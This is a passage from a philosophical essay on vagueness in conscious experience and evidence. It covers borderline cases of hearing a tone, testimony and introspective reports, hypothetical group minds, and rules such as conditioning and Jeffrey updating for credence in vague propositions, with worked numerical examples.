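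Vagueness allows a more modest version of this explanation. Suppose that feeling one's foot requires enough processing of signals from the foot, and nothing settles how much is enough. "She feels her foot" could then be true on lenient ways of making "feels" precise and false on stricter ones. James would in effect have chosen a lenient meaning and Jaynes a strict one, so their disagreement would resemble one over words. But both would also have been mistaken, because neither "she feels it" nor "she does not" would be determinately true. Unlike Dennett's argument, this version leaves many facts determinate, including that she feels her foot when someone steps on it.

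With a correct theory of consciousness, we might be able to tell which explanation is right. But Schwitzgebel points out that to find the brain processes that underlie consciousness, we need a rough idea of which processes are conscious, and the two sides disagree about that.

### How far to trust introspection

Schwitzgebel concludes that introspective reports on this topic are "problematic almost beyond hope". Tim Bayne and Maja Spener defend a more moderate view, on which some introspective judgments deserve more trust than others. For example, your readiness to judge that there *is* something red in front of you supports your judgment that you seem to see something red. Bayne and Spener call judgments with this kind of support "scaffolded". A judgment about whether thinking has its own distinctive feel lacks such support, so it is less secure.

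This distinction fits the experiments well. When Kumar and Srinivasan's participants rated their experience of a photograph, their ratings were modestly related to whether they identified the scene correctly. Between a trial on which someone identified the scene correctly and one on which they didn't, the correct trial has the higher rating about 68 per cent of the time, counting half of the ties. Nobody can check in the same way whether a participant felt her left foot just before the beep, because even certainty that the foot was pressing on the shoe wouldn't establish that she felt it.

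Spener observes in *Consciousness, introspection, and subjective measures* that scientists often describe ratings of clarity as introspective measures. It is not obvious that they always are. Someone who chooses "almost clear" may have examined her experience, or she may have based her answer on how confident she was about the photograph. In the second case, the rating could be a good guide to her performance without being separate evidence of what the experience was like.

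Even an accurate middle rating need not indicate borderline awareness. Someone who accurately reports a "brief glimpse" had a feeling that something appeared, and there is determinately something it is like to have that feeling. Borderline cases of seeing the stimulus would fall between "no experience" and "brief glimpse", where the scale has no step. A person in such a case has to choose one of the two, and may choose differently on another trial just because they are afraid of missing something.

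All-or-none ratings are no better as evidence of a sharp boundary. People who have to decide whether they saw something may, like Ruth and Colin, give a definite answer even if the signal rose gradually. Or the experience itself may change so fast that an experimenter rarely catches it partway. In Sergent and Dehaene's experiment, the word might usually have been plainly visible or plainly invisible, with occasional borderline cases. Similarly, a light on a quick dimmer switch is nearly always clearly bright or clearly dark when someone looks at it, even though there is no exact brightness at which it starts to count as bright.

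## Is a report from a borderline case still good evidence?

Suppose the tone is at level 3, where it is borderline whether the listener hears it, and the experimenter accepts only "yes" or "no". The listener says "yes". Her answer is neither determinately true nor determinately false, but it may still be evidence, because her saying "yes" is distinct from her hearing the tone.

It is normally determinate that she said "yes". The experimenter heard her, and a recording would confirm it. A mumbled "mm" or a half-pressed key may be an exception, but the experimenter can usually ask again. But it is indeterminate whether she hears the tone, and perhaps also whether she believes that she does, since Dorr thinks people may only "sort of" believe things about borderline cases.

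If a thermostat switches the heating on at 17 degrees, the click of the switch is excellent evidence about the temperature, even though it may be borderline whether a room at 17 degrees is cold. A "yes" from the listener also has causes, and anyone who knows enough about them can learn something from it. But the listener, unlike the thermostat, is telling someone something in answer to a question.

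### Reading a sign and taking someone's word

Edward Craig distinguished a good informant from a mere source of information, and Fricker develops the distinction in *Group Testimony?*. If a friend comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, you can tell that it was sunny. If you overhear him telling someone else that he forgot the sun cream, you learn the same thing from his words, but he is still only a source of information for you, because he hasn't told *you* anything. He becomes your informant when you ask about the weather and he answers. You are then trusting him, and he can let you down.

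Fricker illustrates the difference with Annette Baier's example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he overslept, they might be annoyed, but he would not have betrayed their trust. If a neighbour asked him the time and he read it off a watch he knew was unreliable, she could fairly resent it.

An experimenter who uses the listener's answers to calculate her sensitivity and her criterion is treating her more as Kant's neighbours treated him, although she seems to be an informant because she is answering the experimenter's question. According to *Data from Introspective Reports* (Piccinini, 2003), people in everyday life learn from what others tell them about their own minds but don't accept it blindly.

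Taking the listener's word seems to require more of her than treating her answer as a sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses the view that people can learn something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. By Preclusion, the listener does not know whether she hears the tone at level 3, so on this view nobody can learn from her testimony whether she does.

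Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher challenges this view. The teacher does not believe in evolution, but she teaches it accurately from textbooks, and her pupils seem to learn something she does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* mention a weaker requirement, that only the first speaker in a chain has to know. The teacher's case meets it, since the biologists behind the textbooks presumably knew about evolution. The listener would still have to know, because she is the first speaker in any chain of reports about what she hears.

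Another of Lackey's examples suggests that even the first speaker need not know what she reports. An eye doctor tells Persia that some drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours, but they have no effect on her. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and tells Fred. Persia has good reason to distrust her eyes, so she doesn't know there was a badger, but Fred has never heard about the drops and seems to learn it from her. But in this case there determinately was a badger. At level 3, Preclusion applies to the experimenter as well as the listener, so the experimenter cannot know that the listener hears the tone, whether from the listener's answer, a brain scan or anything else. The problem is therefore not that the listener is a poor witness. If Dorr is right to reject Preclusion, it may instead be indeterminate whether the listener has any knowledge to pass on.

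Some philosophers think that a speaker gives her audience an assurance as well as evidence. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that being told something gives us a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence, because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. It is hard to see how the listener could responsibly vouch for "yes" at level 3, since "yes" would not be determinately true however closely she attended. "Sort of" might be a better answer. *Hedged testimony* argues that a hedge changes both what the audience has reason to believe and what the speaker is responsible for. "I think so" suggests that the speaker might be wrong about a definite matter, but "sort of" can be exactly right, in which case she can vouch for it without reservation.

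Even if the listener cannot vouch for her "yes", the experimenter may not lose much evidence. In another of Lackey's cases, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger called Evelyn overhears. Your friend has assured you, not Evelyn, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems just as well supported as yours. The experimenter can likewise treat the listener's "yes" as an overheard remark and ask what it indicates.

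### Hoots, yelps and silence

Dorr's theory of vagueness starts from an example. A explores the jungle for fruit trees, and whenever she finds one, she either hoots or yelps to B. B takes a hoot as evidence that the tree has more fruit and a yelp as evidence that it has less. But his expectations have no sharp cutoff, because after a hoot he never thinks that one number of fruit is much more likely than the next.

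Dorr thinks this makes hoots and yelps vague even if A and B are perfect reasoners, but B must be uncertain about A's expectations. If B knew exactly how likely A thought each of his possible reactions was, he could work out where she would switch from yelping to hooting, and the signals would no longer be vague.

A can tell exactly how many fruit are on a tree. But if there are 65, she may still find it hard to choose a signal, because both a hoot and a yelp are likely to mislead B. She has to make one or the other, because otherwise B won't know she has found a tree.

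Dorr then supposes that B becomes able to see when A has found a tree, though not how much fruit it has. A can now stay silent when either noise would mislead him. B can work this out, so he begins to take her silence as evidence that the number is somewhere in the middle. A can work out that he will do so, which gives her another reason to stay silent in those cases. Her silence has become a third signal, and she can use it without being ignorant of anything about the tree. B also learns more from a hoot or a yelp than before, because he can now assume that either one means the case is not difficult.

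In the same way, someone who stays silent when asked about a borderline case, or who answers "sort of", may simply be avoiding a misleading answer. One objection is that people are reluctant to say "yes" or "no" even when they can't mislead anyone, for example in an exam. Dorr answers that an examiner judges a reply as if the candidate were trying to inform someone. If a candidate says "yes" when asked whether a two-thirds-full glass is pretty full, the examiner may conclude that she is bad at judging how full a glass is or does not understand the phrase. This may also explain why a listener hesitates at level 3 even though she knows the experimenter set the volume.

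Unlike A, who knows exactly how many fruit there are, the listener has no exact measure of how strongly the tone registers with her. She may therefore stay silent because she cannot tell, rather than because both answers would mislead. To separate these cases, the experimenter could offer both "I don't know" and "sort of" as answers, though some listeners might not use them as intended. If the experimenter accepts only "yes" or "no", the listener is in A's original position. If the experimenter allows silence but discards the trials without an answer, she may be discarding the borderline cases.

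### What "yes" supports

Suppose a colleague in another room reads the listener's answer to a single trial. He knows that the five levels were equally likely. He also knows from many earlier trials that her chance of saying "yes" is 0.02 at level 1, 0.2 at level 2, 0.5 at level 3, 0.8 at level 4 and 0.98 at level 5 (these numbers are invented). He needs figures for this particular listener because someone with a different criterion would have different chances.

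The answer is "yes". Because the levels were equally likely at first, the new probability of each level is its chance of "yes" divided by the total of the five chances, which is 2.5. Levels 1 to 5 now have probabilities of 0.008, 0.08, 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392.

So far the colleague has learned only about the loudness of the tone. To learn whether she hears it, he also needs to know the level at which hearing starts. Suppose that whether she hears the tone depends only on its level, and that there are four admissible sharpenings of "hears the tone", on which hearing starts at level 2, 3, 4 or 5. On each sharpening, the probability that she hears the tone is the sum of the probabilities of the levels at or above the one where hearing starts.

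| Hearing starts at | Probability of hearing before the answer | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0.8 | 0.992 |
| Level 3 | 0.6 | 0.912 |
| Level 4 | 0.4 | 0.712 |
| Level 5 | 0.2 | 0.392 |

On every sharpening of "hears", her "yes" raises the probability that she hears the tone. She is more likely to say "yes" to louder tones, so wherever hearing starts, she says "yes" more often above that point than below it. A supervaluationist can therefore say without qualification that her "yes" supports the claim that she hears the tone.

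It is indeterminate how strongly her "yes" supports the claim that she hears the tone. If hearing starts at level 2, she is 31 times as likely to say "yes" when she hears the tone as when she does not. If it starts at level 5, she is only about 2.6 times as likely. It is also indeterminate whether she now probably hears the tone, because the probability is above one half on three of the sharpenings but not on the strictest.

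### What "sort of" supports

Suppose the experimenter also accepts "sort of", and the chances of this answer at levels 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. The listener will say "yes" and "no" less often than before, since the chances of the three answers must add up to 1 at each level. If the answer is "sort of", levels 1 to 5 have probabilities of about 0.026, 0.263, 0.421, 0.263 and 0.026.

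| Hearing starts at | Probability of hearing before the answer | After "sort of" |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0.8 | 0.974 |
| Level 3 | 0.6 | 0.711 |
| Level 4 | 0.4 | 0.289 |
| Level 5 | 0.2 | 0.026 |

The answer "sort of" raises the probability that she hears the tone if hearing starts at level 2 or 3, and lowers it if hearing starts at level 4 or 5. It is therefore indeterminate whether her answer is evidence for or against that claim. The answer is still relevant, because it changes the probability by at least 11 percentage points on every sharpening.

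An epistemicist will say that one row of the table is correct and that nobody can know which. If the colleague is an epistemicist and thinks the four rows are equally likely, his credence that she hears the tone starts at 0.5. In the original experiment, "yes" would raise it to about 0.75. "Sort of" leaves it at 0.5, because the possible increases and decreases cancel out. A supervaluationist could do the same arithmetic but would deny that there is a correct row to be uncertain about.

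Both can agree that "sort of" is very good evidence that the case is borderline. The sharpenings disagree about levels 2, 3 and 4, so those are the borderline levels in this example. "Sort of" raises the probability that the tone was at one of them from 0.6 to about 0.95. When the listener could answer only "yes" or "no", a "yes" did not change this probability.

Allowing the answer "sort of" can also make "yes" more informative, just as A's hoots became more informative once she could stay silent. Suppose the chances of "yes" at levels 1 to 5 are now 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.45 and 0.95. If hearing starts at level 5, a "yes" raises the probability of hearing from 0.2 to 0.61, rather than to 0.39 as it did without "sort of". On the other three sharpenings, it raises the probability above 0.9.

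These results depend on which sharpenings are admissible. If only levels 2 and 3 were admissible starting points, "sort of" would determinately support the claim that she hears the tone. If it is vague which starting points are admissible, it may also be vague whether the direction of support is indeterminate.

### A message that may or may not come from another mind

In these examples it is clear whose experience the report is about. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes a system in which this may be indeterminate too. Inspired by Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, the system consists of a computer called Aleph that orbits a planet and exchanges signals with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that computers can have minds and that what matters is how they process information.

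If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures and sounds, there is presumably one mind. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange only simple messages, there are 201. In some of the many cases in between, the connections may be too close for there to be determinately 201 minds but not close enough for there to be determinately one.

Suppose twenty of the robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen represent half of the flowers as blue, and the other four represent 70 per cent as blue. Aleph could adopt the majority's figure or the average, 54 per cent, and send it back to the robots. It might then check whether one robot, A3, has changed its figure as expected, and A3 might send a signal to confirm this. The check is introspection if Aleph and A3 belong to the same mind, but if they are different minds, A3 is communicating with Aleph. If it is indeterminate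 whether they are the same mind, the signal is neither determinately introspection nor determinately communication.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that if there must always be a definite number of minds, a tiny extra connection could turn 201 minds into one, even though the robots would behave and answer questions almost exactly as before.

The indeterminacy need not make A3's signal less useful to Aleph as a sign. Its value depends on how reliably A3 sends it when A3 has changed its figure, and an engineer could measure this without knowing how many minds there were. Similarly, agreement among sixteen robots is weak evidence about the flowers if all their cameras have the same fault, whether they are sixteen minds or one.

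But it may be indeterminate whether the signal is testimony. If Moran is right, testimony gives Aleph a special kind of reason only if someone else has taken responsibility for the truth of the message. Schwitzgebel and Nelson raise a similar question when they ask who is making a promise that comes from A3's mouth. In their 2025 paper, they also suggest that a mental state in such a system might be indeterminate between "I am seeing red" and "We are seeing red".

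They think there may be human cases too. The Hogan twins have overlapping brains and can report each other's sensory experiences. Some of what passes between them may be neither determinately introspection nor determinately communication, but their reports could still be accurate.

### When indeterminacy spoils the evidence

The colleague learned something from "yes" because he did not know how loud the tone was, whereas the experimenter had set it to level 3 herself. In this simple example, whether the listener hears the tone depends only on its level, so the experimenter can already work out, for each sharpening, whether the listener hears it, and the answer adds nothing. In practice, the same tone may register more strongly on some trials than on others. If so, the experimenter can use the answer as evidence of how strongly it registered, much as the colleague used it as evidence of loudness.

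The colleague also relied on knowing how often the listener says "yes" at each level. The experimenter can learn this by playing tones of known loudness and counting the "yes" answers, without deciding at which levels the listener hears anything. For unattended feelings, such as the feeling of one's feet in one's shoes, it is much less clear what to measure.

Indeterminacy causes more trouble if the experimenter asks how often the listener is *right*. When she can answer only "yes" or "no", she is right on about 69 per cent of trials if hearing starts at level 2 or 5, and on about 81 per cent if it starts at level 3 or 4. If all four starting levels are admissible sharpenings, it is indeterminate how reliable she is about her own hearing. More trials would give the experimenter better estimates of how often she says "yes" at each level, but would not remove this indeterminacy.

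Her answers are least useful for finding the exact point at which hearing starts. Psychologists often define a listener's threshold as the level at which she says "yes" half the time, which is level 3 in this example. This is a useful way to make "hears" precise, but another laboratory could require "yes" three quarters of the time, which would put the threshold nearly at level 4. Her answers would not show that either laboratory had found the point at which she starts to hear the tone.

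## How should one update when it is vague what one has learned?

The colleague in the other room learned something precise, that the listener said "yes". But people also seem to learn vague things. Suppose a friend who was at the experiment tells you that the tone was fairly loud, and you trust her. It may be clear what you have learned, but "fairly loud" has borderline cases, so it is not obvious how confident you should be that the tone was at level 4 or 5.

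It can also be vague *whether* someone has learned a thing, even if the thing itself is precise.

### When it is borderline whether someone knows

Nora is in bed, wondering whether a technician has repaired her refrigerator. Her credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the repair worked is 0.5. It would be 0.9 if she learned that the refrigerator was humming. The refrigerator is humming, and she thinks she can hear it, but the sound is so faint that it is borderline whether she knows that it is humming or has merely guessed right.

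Williamson holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. On this view, unlike those in Descartes's tradition, Nora's evidence can include facts about refrigerators as well as experiences, but it excludes any experience she does not know she is having. If Williamson is right, it is borderline whether her evidence includes the fact that the refrigerator is humming.

The standard rule for learning is conditioning. If *P*₀ stands for your credences before you learn *E*, and *P*₁ for your credences afterwards, then for any hypothesis *H*

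*P*₁(*H*) = *P*₀(*H* | *E*) = *P*₀(*H* and *E*) / *P*₀(*E*).

On a lenient sharpening of "knows", Nora knows that the refrigerator is humming, and the rule raises her credence in the repair from 0.5 to 0.9. On a strict sharpening, she has not learned this, and her credence should stay at 0.5. It is therefore indeterminate what her credence should be. If she adopted the midpoint, 0.7, her credence would be wrong on both sharpenings.

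The gap will often be smaller, because she determinately knows something weaker, such as that she seems to hear a hum. If that alone would justify a credence of 0.8, her credence should be 0.8 on one sharpening and 0.9 on the other. But it may also be borderline whether she seems to hear a hum. So the problem also arises for theories other than Williamson's. If a person's evidence is how things seem to her, it is vague what her evidence is whenever it is vague how things seem.

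Nora cannot know that she is in this position, though someone else could. Nobody can know something false, and it is not vague whether the refrigerator is humming. So if it is borderline whether she knows that it is humming, then it *is* humming. If she knew that her case was borderline, she could work this out and would then know that it is humming, so her case would not be borderline.

Preclusion restricts how such cases can arise. If it were borderline whether the refrigerator was humming, Preclusion would imply that Nora did not know that it was, so the hum would not be part of her evidence. In her actual case, the vagueness comes from "knows". If Dorr is right to reject Preclusion, it could be borderline whether a borderline hum was part of her evidence.

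*K ⊈ E* (2017) uses a chain of inferences, much like a sorites series, to argue that some of what we know is not evidence. People can gain knowledge from their evidence by inference that falls short of strict proof. If everything they know is evidence, each conclusion becomes evidence for the next. Suppose that a listener who has heard the tone at every step so far can know that she will hear it at the next step. This would become part of her evidence and support the same conclusion about the step after that. She would soon have evidence about many steps that nobody had played. Williamson gives essentially the same reason for denying that every justified true belief is evidence. He could reply that the knowledge stops somewhere along the chain, but then it will usually be vague where it stops, and therefore vague what the listener's evidence is.

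### How confident to be in a borderline case

Now suppose you know that the tone was at level 3, and that this is a borderline case of "fairly loud". There is nothing more to find out about the volume. How confident should you be that the tone was fairly loud? The answer affects how much your confidence in level 3 should change when you don't know the level and your friend tells you that the tone was fairly loud.

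Hartry Field argues that you should have credence 0 that the tone was fairly loud and credence 0 that it was not. This breaks the usual rule that the two credences must add up to 1. Field sometimes represents the attitude by the whole interval from 0 to 1 instead. Santorio and Williams, in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, think he is better read as treating that interval as minimal confidence too, rather than as agnosticism. That reading would make his two descriptions consistent.

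Stephen Schiffer thinks that we are ambivalent about borderline cases. We feel some pull towards each answer, which is different from being unsure whether a coin will land heads. He calls this attitude "vagueness-related partial belief" and thinks it obeys different rules from ordinary credence. Suppose Harry is borderline tall, borderline bald and borderline funny, and you half-believe that he is each of these. If these were ordinary credences in independent claims, your credence that he is all three should be ½ × ½ × ½, or an eighth, the same as your credence that three fair coins will all land heads. But it seems reasonable to half-believe that Harry is all three.

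MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, finds this distinction compelling but thinks Schiffer's rules don't work. Schiffer takes his rules for clear borderline cases from Łukasiewicz, so you believe a conjunction as much as the part you believe less. Suppose Tek is taller than Tim, both are borderline tall, and you believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. You then also believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is not tall. Schiffer's rules therefore imply that you should believe to degree 0.4 that both men are tall, and to the same degree that Tim is tall and Tek is not, even though Tim is shorter.

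Schiffer's rules also give inconsistent results when someone is partly uncertain and partly ambivalent. He requires your ordinary and vagueness-related beliefs in a claim and in its negation to add up to 1. MacFarlane considers two unrelated claims. For each, you have 0.3 of each kind of belief that it is true and 0.2 of each kind that it is false. For their conjunction, Schiffer's rules give 0.09 of ordinary belief and 0.3 of vagueness-related belief that it is true, and 0.36 and 0.2 that it is false. These add up to only 0.95. There may be rules that avoid this problem, but Schiffer has not stated any.

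Andrew Bacon argues in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018) that ordinary credence is enough. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, reconstructs one of Bacon's arguments. If Harry has exactly 30,000 hairs and is borderline bald, you can reasonably be unsure whether he is bald, even if you know every precise fact about him. Your uncertainty must then be about something other than a precise proposition, because you know which of those are true. Bacon concludes that there are vague propositions, which obey classical logic and can have any probability between 0 and 1.

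Ordinary credences handle Tek and Tim correctly. Since Tek is taller, your credence that Tim is tall and Tek is not should be 0. But Bacon seems committed to a credence of an eighth that all three claims about Harry are true, if they are independent, and to a far smaller credence in the corresponding conjunction for someone who is borderline in twenty independent ways. Neither Bacon nor Schiffer gets the intuitive answer in both examples.

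Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, works out the right credence separately on each sharpening. In his example, a colour patch is hidden in a bag, and you are 50 per cent sure that it is clearly red and 50 per cent sure that it is a certain borderline shade. "Red" has two sharpenings. Your credence that the patch is red should be 1 on the sharpening that counts the borderline shade as red, and 0.5 on the other. It is indeterminate which credence is right, but 0.75 is determinately wrong, just as 0.7 was for Nora.

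Nicholas Smith, who thinks that truth comes in degrees, would give a different answer. He holds that your degree of belief in a claim should equal the degree of truth you expect it to have. If "the patch is red" is half true of the borderline shade, you should believe it to degree 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, argues that Smith's account fails and that we should not expect a theory of vagueness to give a single detailed account of how much to believe.

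On Williams's view, you can have a definite credence while it is indeterminate whether that credence is the right one. Susanna Rinard thinks that in a borderline case the credence itself is indeterminate, and that we can say only that it lies within a certain range. *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* points out that many of our credences are imprecise. For example, no single exact number best represents how confident you are that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. Philosophers often represent such a state by a set of probability functions. *Vagueness and imprecise credence* proposes instead that the word "credence" is vague, and applies supervaluationism to it. "Your credence is below 0.1" would then be true if it was true on every way of making "credence" precise.

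The table below compares four of these views, assuming that Harry is a clear borderline case in all three respects and that Bacon would give each claim a credence of one half.

| | "Harry is tall" | "Harry is not tall" | "Harry is tall, bald and funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Schiffer | ½ (vagueness-related) | ½ (vagueness-related) | ½ (vagueness-related) |
| Bacon | ½ | ½ | ⅛ |
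| Williams | 1 or 0, depending on the sharpening | 0 or 1, depending on the sharpening | 1 or 0, depending on the sharpening |

### A proof that favours Field

Few philosophers accept Field's answer, but Santorio and Williams show that it follows from a plausible principle and some standard assumptions about learning. The principle, which they call Certainty, is that if you are certain of something, you ought to be certain that it is determinately so. It would be strange to bet at any odds that Frida is tall if you suspected that she was not determinately tall.

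1. If you learned that the tone was fairly loud, you would be certain that it was fairly loud.
2. By Certainty, you ought then to be certain that it was *determinately* fairly loud.
3. So your credence now that it was determinately fairly loud, given that it was fairly loud, should be 1.
4. If your credence in one thing given another is 1, you should be at least as confident of the first as of the second.
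5. So you should be at least as confident that the tone was determinately fairly loud as that it was fairly loud.

Suppose you are certain that level 3 is borderline and that the tone was at level 3. Your credence that it was determinately fairly loud is then 0, so by line 5, your credence that it was fairly loud should also be 0. The same reasoning applies to "the tone was not fairly loud", so you should reject both claims, as Field says.

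Santorio and Williams find this very hard to believe. If the future is indeterminate, as some philosophers think, then it is now indeterminate whether you will catch your train this afternoon, but you still should not be certain that you won't. Weakening Certainty does not help much. If being certain of something requires only being *nearly* certain that it is determinately so, the proof still shows that your credence in a known borderline case should be close to 0.

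One way out is to deny that anyone can learn just that the tone was fairly loud. Perhaps we can learn only perfectly determinate things, so that whoever learns that the tone was fairly loud also learns that it was determinately so. Santorio and Williams report that, given standard assumptions about probability, Certainty is equivalent to this claim about learning. So anyone who thinks that we learn vague things but accepts the rest of the standard theory has to give up Certainty. Bacon thinks that we do learn vague things, and argues that what we learn from perception, reflection and other people is inexact and may be vague.

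### Learning that a tone was fairly loud

In Spencer's version of Bacon's argument, a reliable person tells you that Harry is bald. You should become more confident that he has one hair than that he has 30,000, even if you thought these equally likely before, and you should not rule out either. Conditioning on a precise proposition cannot have this effect when the two possibilities are fully specific, because it either eliminates a possibility or keeps its probability in the same ratio to those of the other surviving possibilities. So if you learn a proposition and update by conditioning, the proposition must be vague.

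Suppose the tone was equally likely to be at any of the five levels. To condition on "the tone was fairly loud", you need your credence that it was fairly loud given each level. Say these credences are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Multiplying each by 0.2 and adding the results gives 0.5, which is how confident you were that the tone was fairly loud before your friend told you. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives your new credence in the corresponding level.

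| Level | Credence before | Credence in "fairly loud" at this level | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Your credence that the tone was at level 4 or 5 rises from 0.4 to 0.7. You have ruled out only level 1, but your credence has also shifted from the quieter levels to the louder ones.

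This resembles a rule that Richard Jeffrey proposed for cases in which nobody learns anything for certain. In his example, which Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, discusses, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, the person has credence 0.3 that it is green, 0.3 that it is blue and 0.4 that it is violet. Afterwards these are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Jeffrey's rule then says how to adjust one's other credences. As *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021) states it, in slightly different notation,

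*P*₁(*H*) = Σ *P*₀(*H* | *E*ⱼ) × *P*₁(*E*ⱼ),

where the *E*ⱼ are possibilities of which exactly one is true. Suppose a certain mill made half of all the green cloth, a fifth of the blue and none of the violet. Before the look, the probability that it made this piece was 0.15 + 0.06, or 0.21. Afterwards it is 0.35 + 0.05, or 0.4. The rule is valid only if the look has not changed the probability of *H* given each colour.

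Bacon shows that, on certain assumptions, conditioning on a vague proposition is equivalent to Jeffrey conditioning on precise ones. In the example, learning that the tone was fairly loud has the same effect on your views about precise matters as shifting your credences in the five levels to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If a tone at level 4 or 5 always wakes the experimenter's dog and a quieter one never does, you should now be 0.7 confident that the dog woke up, whichever way you update.

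The two methods give "the tone was fairly loud" different probabilities. If you condition on it, you become certain of it, but if you only shift your credences in the levels, Jeffrey's rule gives it a probability of 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.4, or 0.75. The rule requires your credences given each level to stay the same, and here they don't, because learning that the tone was fairly loud changes your credence that it was fairly loud given, say, level 3.

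Suppose that level 5 is the only level that is determinately fairly loud. After conditioning, you are certain that the tone was fairly loud, but your credence that it was determinately fairly loud is only 0.4. Bacon therefore has to reject Certainty. Someone who wants to keep Certainty could shift only their credences in the levels, leaving them with a credence of 0.75 that the tone was fairly loud. They would agree with Bacon about the tone's volume, but would have to remain unsure of something that a trusted friend had just said.

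A supervaluationist who followed Williams would calculate differently. On each sharpening, "fairly loud" means "at or above a certain level", so your friend has told you something precise.

| "Fairly loud" starts at | Levels still possible | Credence in level 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 |
| Level 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 |
| Level 4 | 4, 5 | 1 |
| Level 5 | 5 | 1 |

All four results are above the original 0.4, so her statement determinately supports the claim that the tone was at level 4 or 5. But it is indeterminate how strongly, and 0.7 is not right on any sharpening.

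An epistemicist can explain why Bacon's answer still looks sensible. She thinks that one of the four starting points is correct. If she initially finds them equally likely, her credences that the tone was fairly loud given each level will match those in the first table. She also learns about the starting point from what she hears, since a tone is more likely to count as fairly loud if the standard is low. Her credences in the four starting points therefore change from 0.25 each to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Weighting the results in the last column by these new credences gives 0.7.

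One might also doubt that you have to learn anything vague from your friend. You could condition on the precise fact that she *said* the tone was fairly loud, much as the colleague conditioned on the listener's "yes". You would need to know how likely she was to say it at each sound level, but not where "fairly loud" starts. So testimony is not the best example for Bacon.

Perception is a better example. If you hear the tone yourself, there may be no remark to condition on, and you may not be able to condition on exactly how it sounded either. Jeffrey doubted that anyone looking at the cloth could put the precise quality of the experience into words. He thought the best we can do is describe how looking changed the person's credences. If experiences are themselves vague, as McKee argues, there may also be no precise description of what they represent.

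### Must people who agree on the precise facts agree on the vague ones?

Bacon's result relies on a principle he calls Rational Supervenience. According to this principle, perfectly rational people who fully grasp the relevant concepts but have no evidence yet all agree on how probable each vague proposition is, given any complete description of the precise facts. So if two such people disagree about whether Harry is bald, they must also disagree about something precise, such as how many hairs he probably has.

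In the tone example, if the level is the only precise fact that matters, every such person will use the same five credences in "fairly loud". The effect of learning that the tone was fairly loud then depends only on one's prior credences in the levels.

MacFarlane objects that this principle is too strong. Suppose Amy and Beth start without evidence and then learn every precise fact about Harry's head. Amy's credence that he is bald is 0.82, and Beth's is 0.78. On Bacon's view, at least one of them is irrational or confused about baldness, much like someone who thinks that a male cat could be a vixen. It is then hard to see how two ordinary people could ever share a concept. Bacon also derives the principle from a more basic theory of what makes a proposition vague, but that theory is attractive only if one already thinks that people who agree on all precise matters cannot rationally disagree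 about vague ones. Bacon himself points out that epistemicists, who think there is a hidden fact about where baldness begins, have no reason to accept the principle, since two rational people could have different hunches about that fact.

The arithmetic still works if the principle is false. Suppose Beth's credences that the tone was fairly loud, given levels 1 to 5, are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. When she learns that it was fairly loud, her credence in level 4 or 5 should rise to 0.76, whereas yours rose to 0.7. You can both still update by conditioning, which for each of you still has the same effect on credences about the levels as a Jeffrey shift. But there is no longer a single answer to how strongly "the tone was fairly loud" supports a loud level.

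Disagreements about consciousness are a harder test. Geoffrey Hall uses zombies and inverted colours to argue that people may agree on every physical fact and still coherently disagree about experience. Suppose Ingrid and Paul know every physical fact about a creature that is physically just like you. Ingrid thinks it is conscious, and Paul thinks it is a zombie. Or suppose both think it is conscious, but Paul thinks a ripe tomato looks to it the way grass looks to most people. Neither seems to have reasoned badly or misunderstood the word "conscious" or "red".

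If the physical facts are the only precise facts, Ingrid and Paul disagree only about vague matters, and Rational Supervenience implies that at least one of them is irrational or confused. Saying that zombies are impossible doesn't avoid this result, because the principle is about what people can rationally believe, and a materialist can think that zombies are impossible without thinking that Paul is confused.

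Bacon could reply that there are precise facts about experience too. This is fairly plausible for colours, since Ingrid and Paul may disagree about precisely which shade the creature experiences. Spencer similarly assumes that each feeling is painful to a precise degree, but that it is vague how painful a feeling must be to count as a pain. If so, learning that someone is in pain is much like learning that a tone was fairly loud, with degrees of painfulness in place of sound levels.

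The reply is less plausible when the question is whether the creature has any experience at all. Ingrid and Paul would have to disagree about something precise that underlies consciousness but is not physical, perhaps something like Tye's consciousness*. Alternatively, consciousness could itself be precise. Their disagreement would then not threaten the principle, but there would be no borderline cases of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and others who expect such cases and think consciousness depends only on the physical facts must either say that Ingrid or Paul is confused or reject Rational Supervenience, at least for consciousness. Rejecting it seems better, because thoughtful people disagree about zombies even after long reflection.

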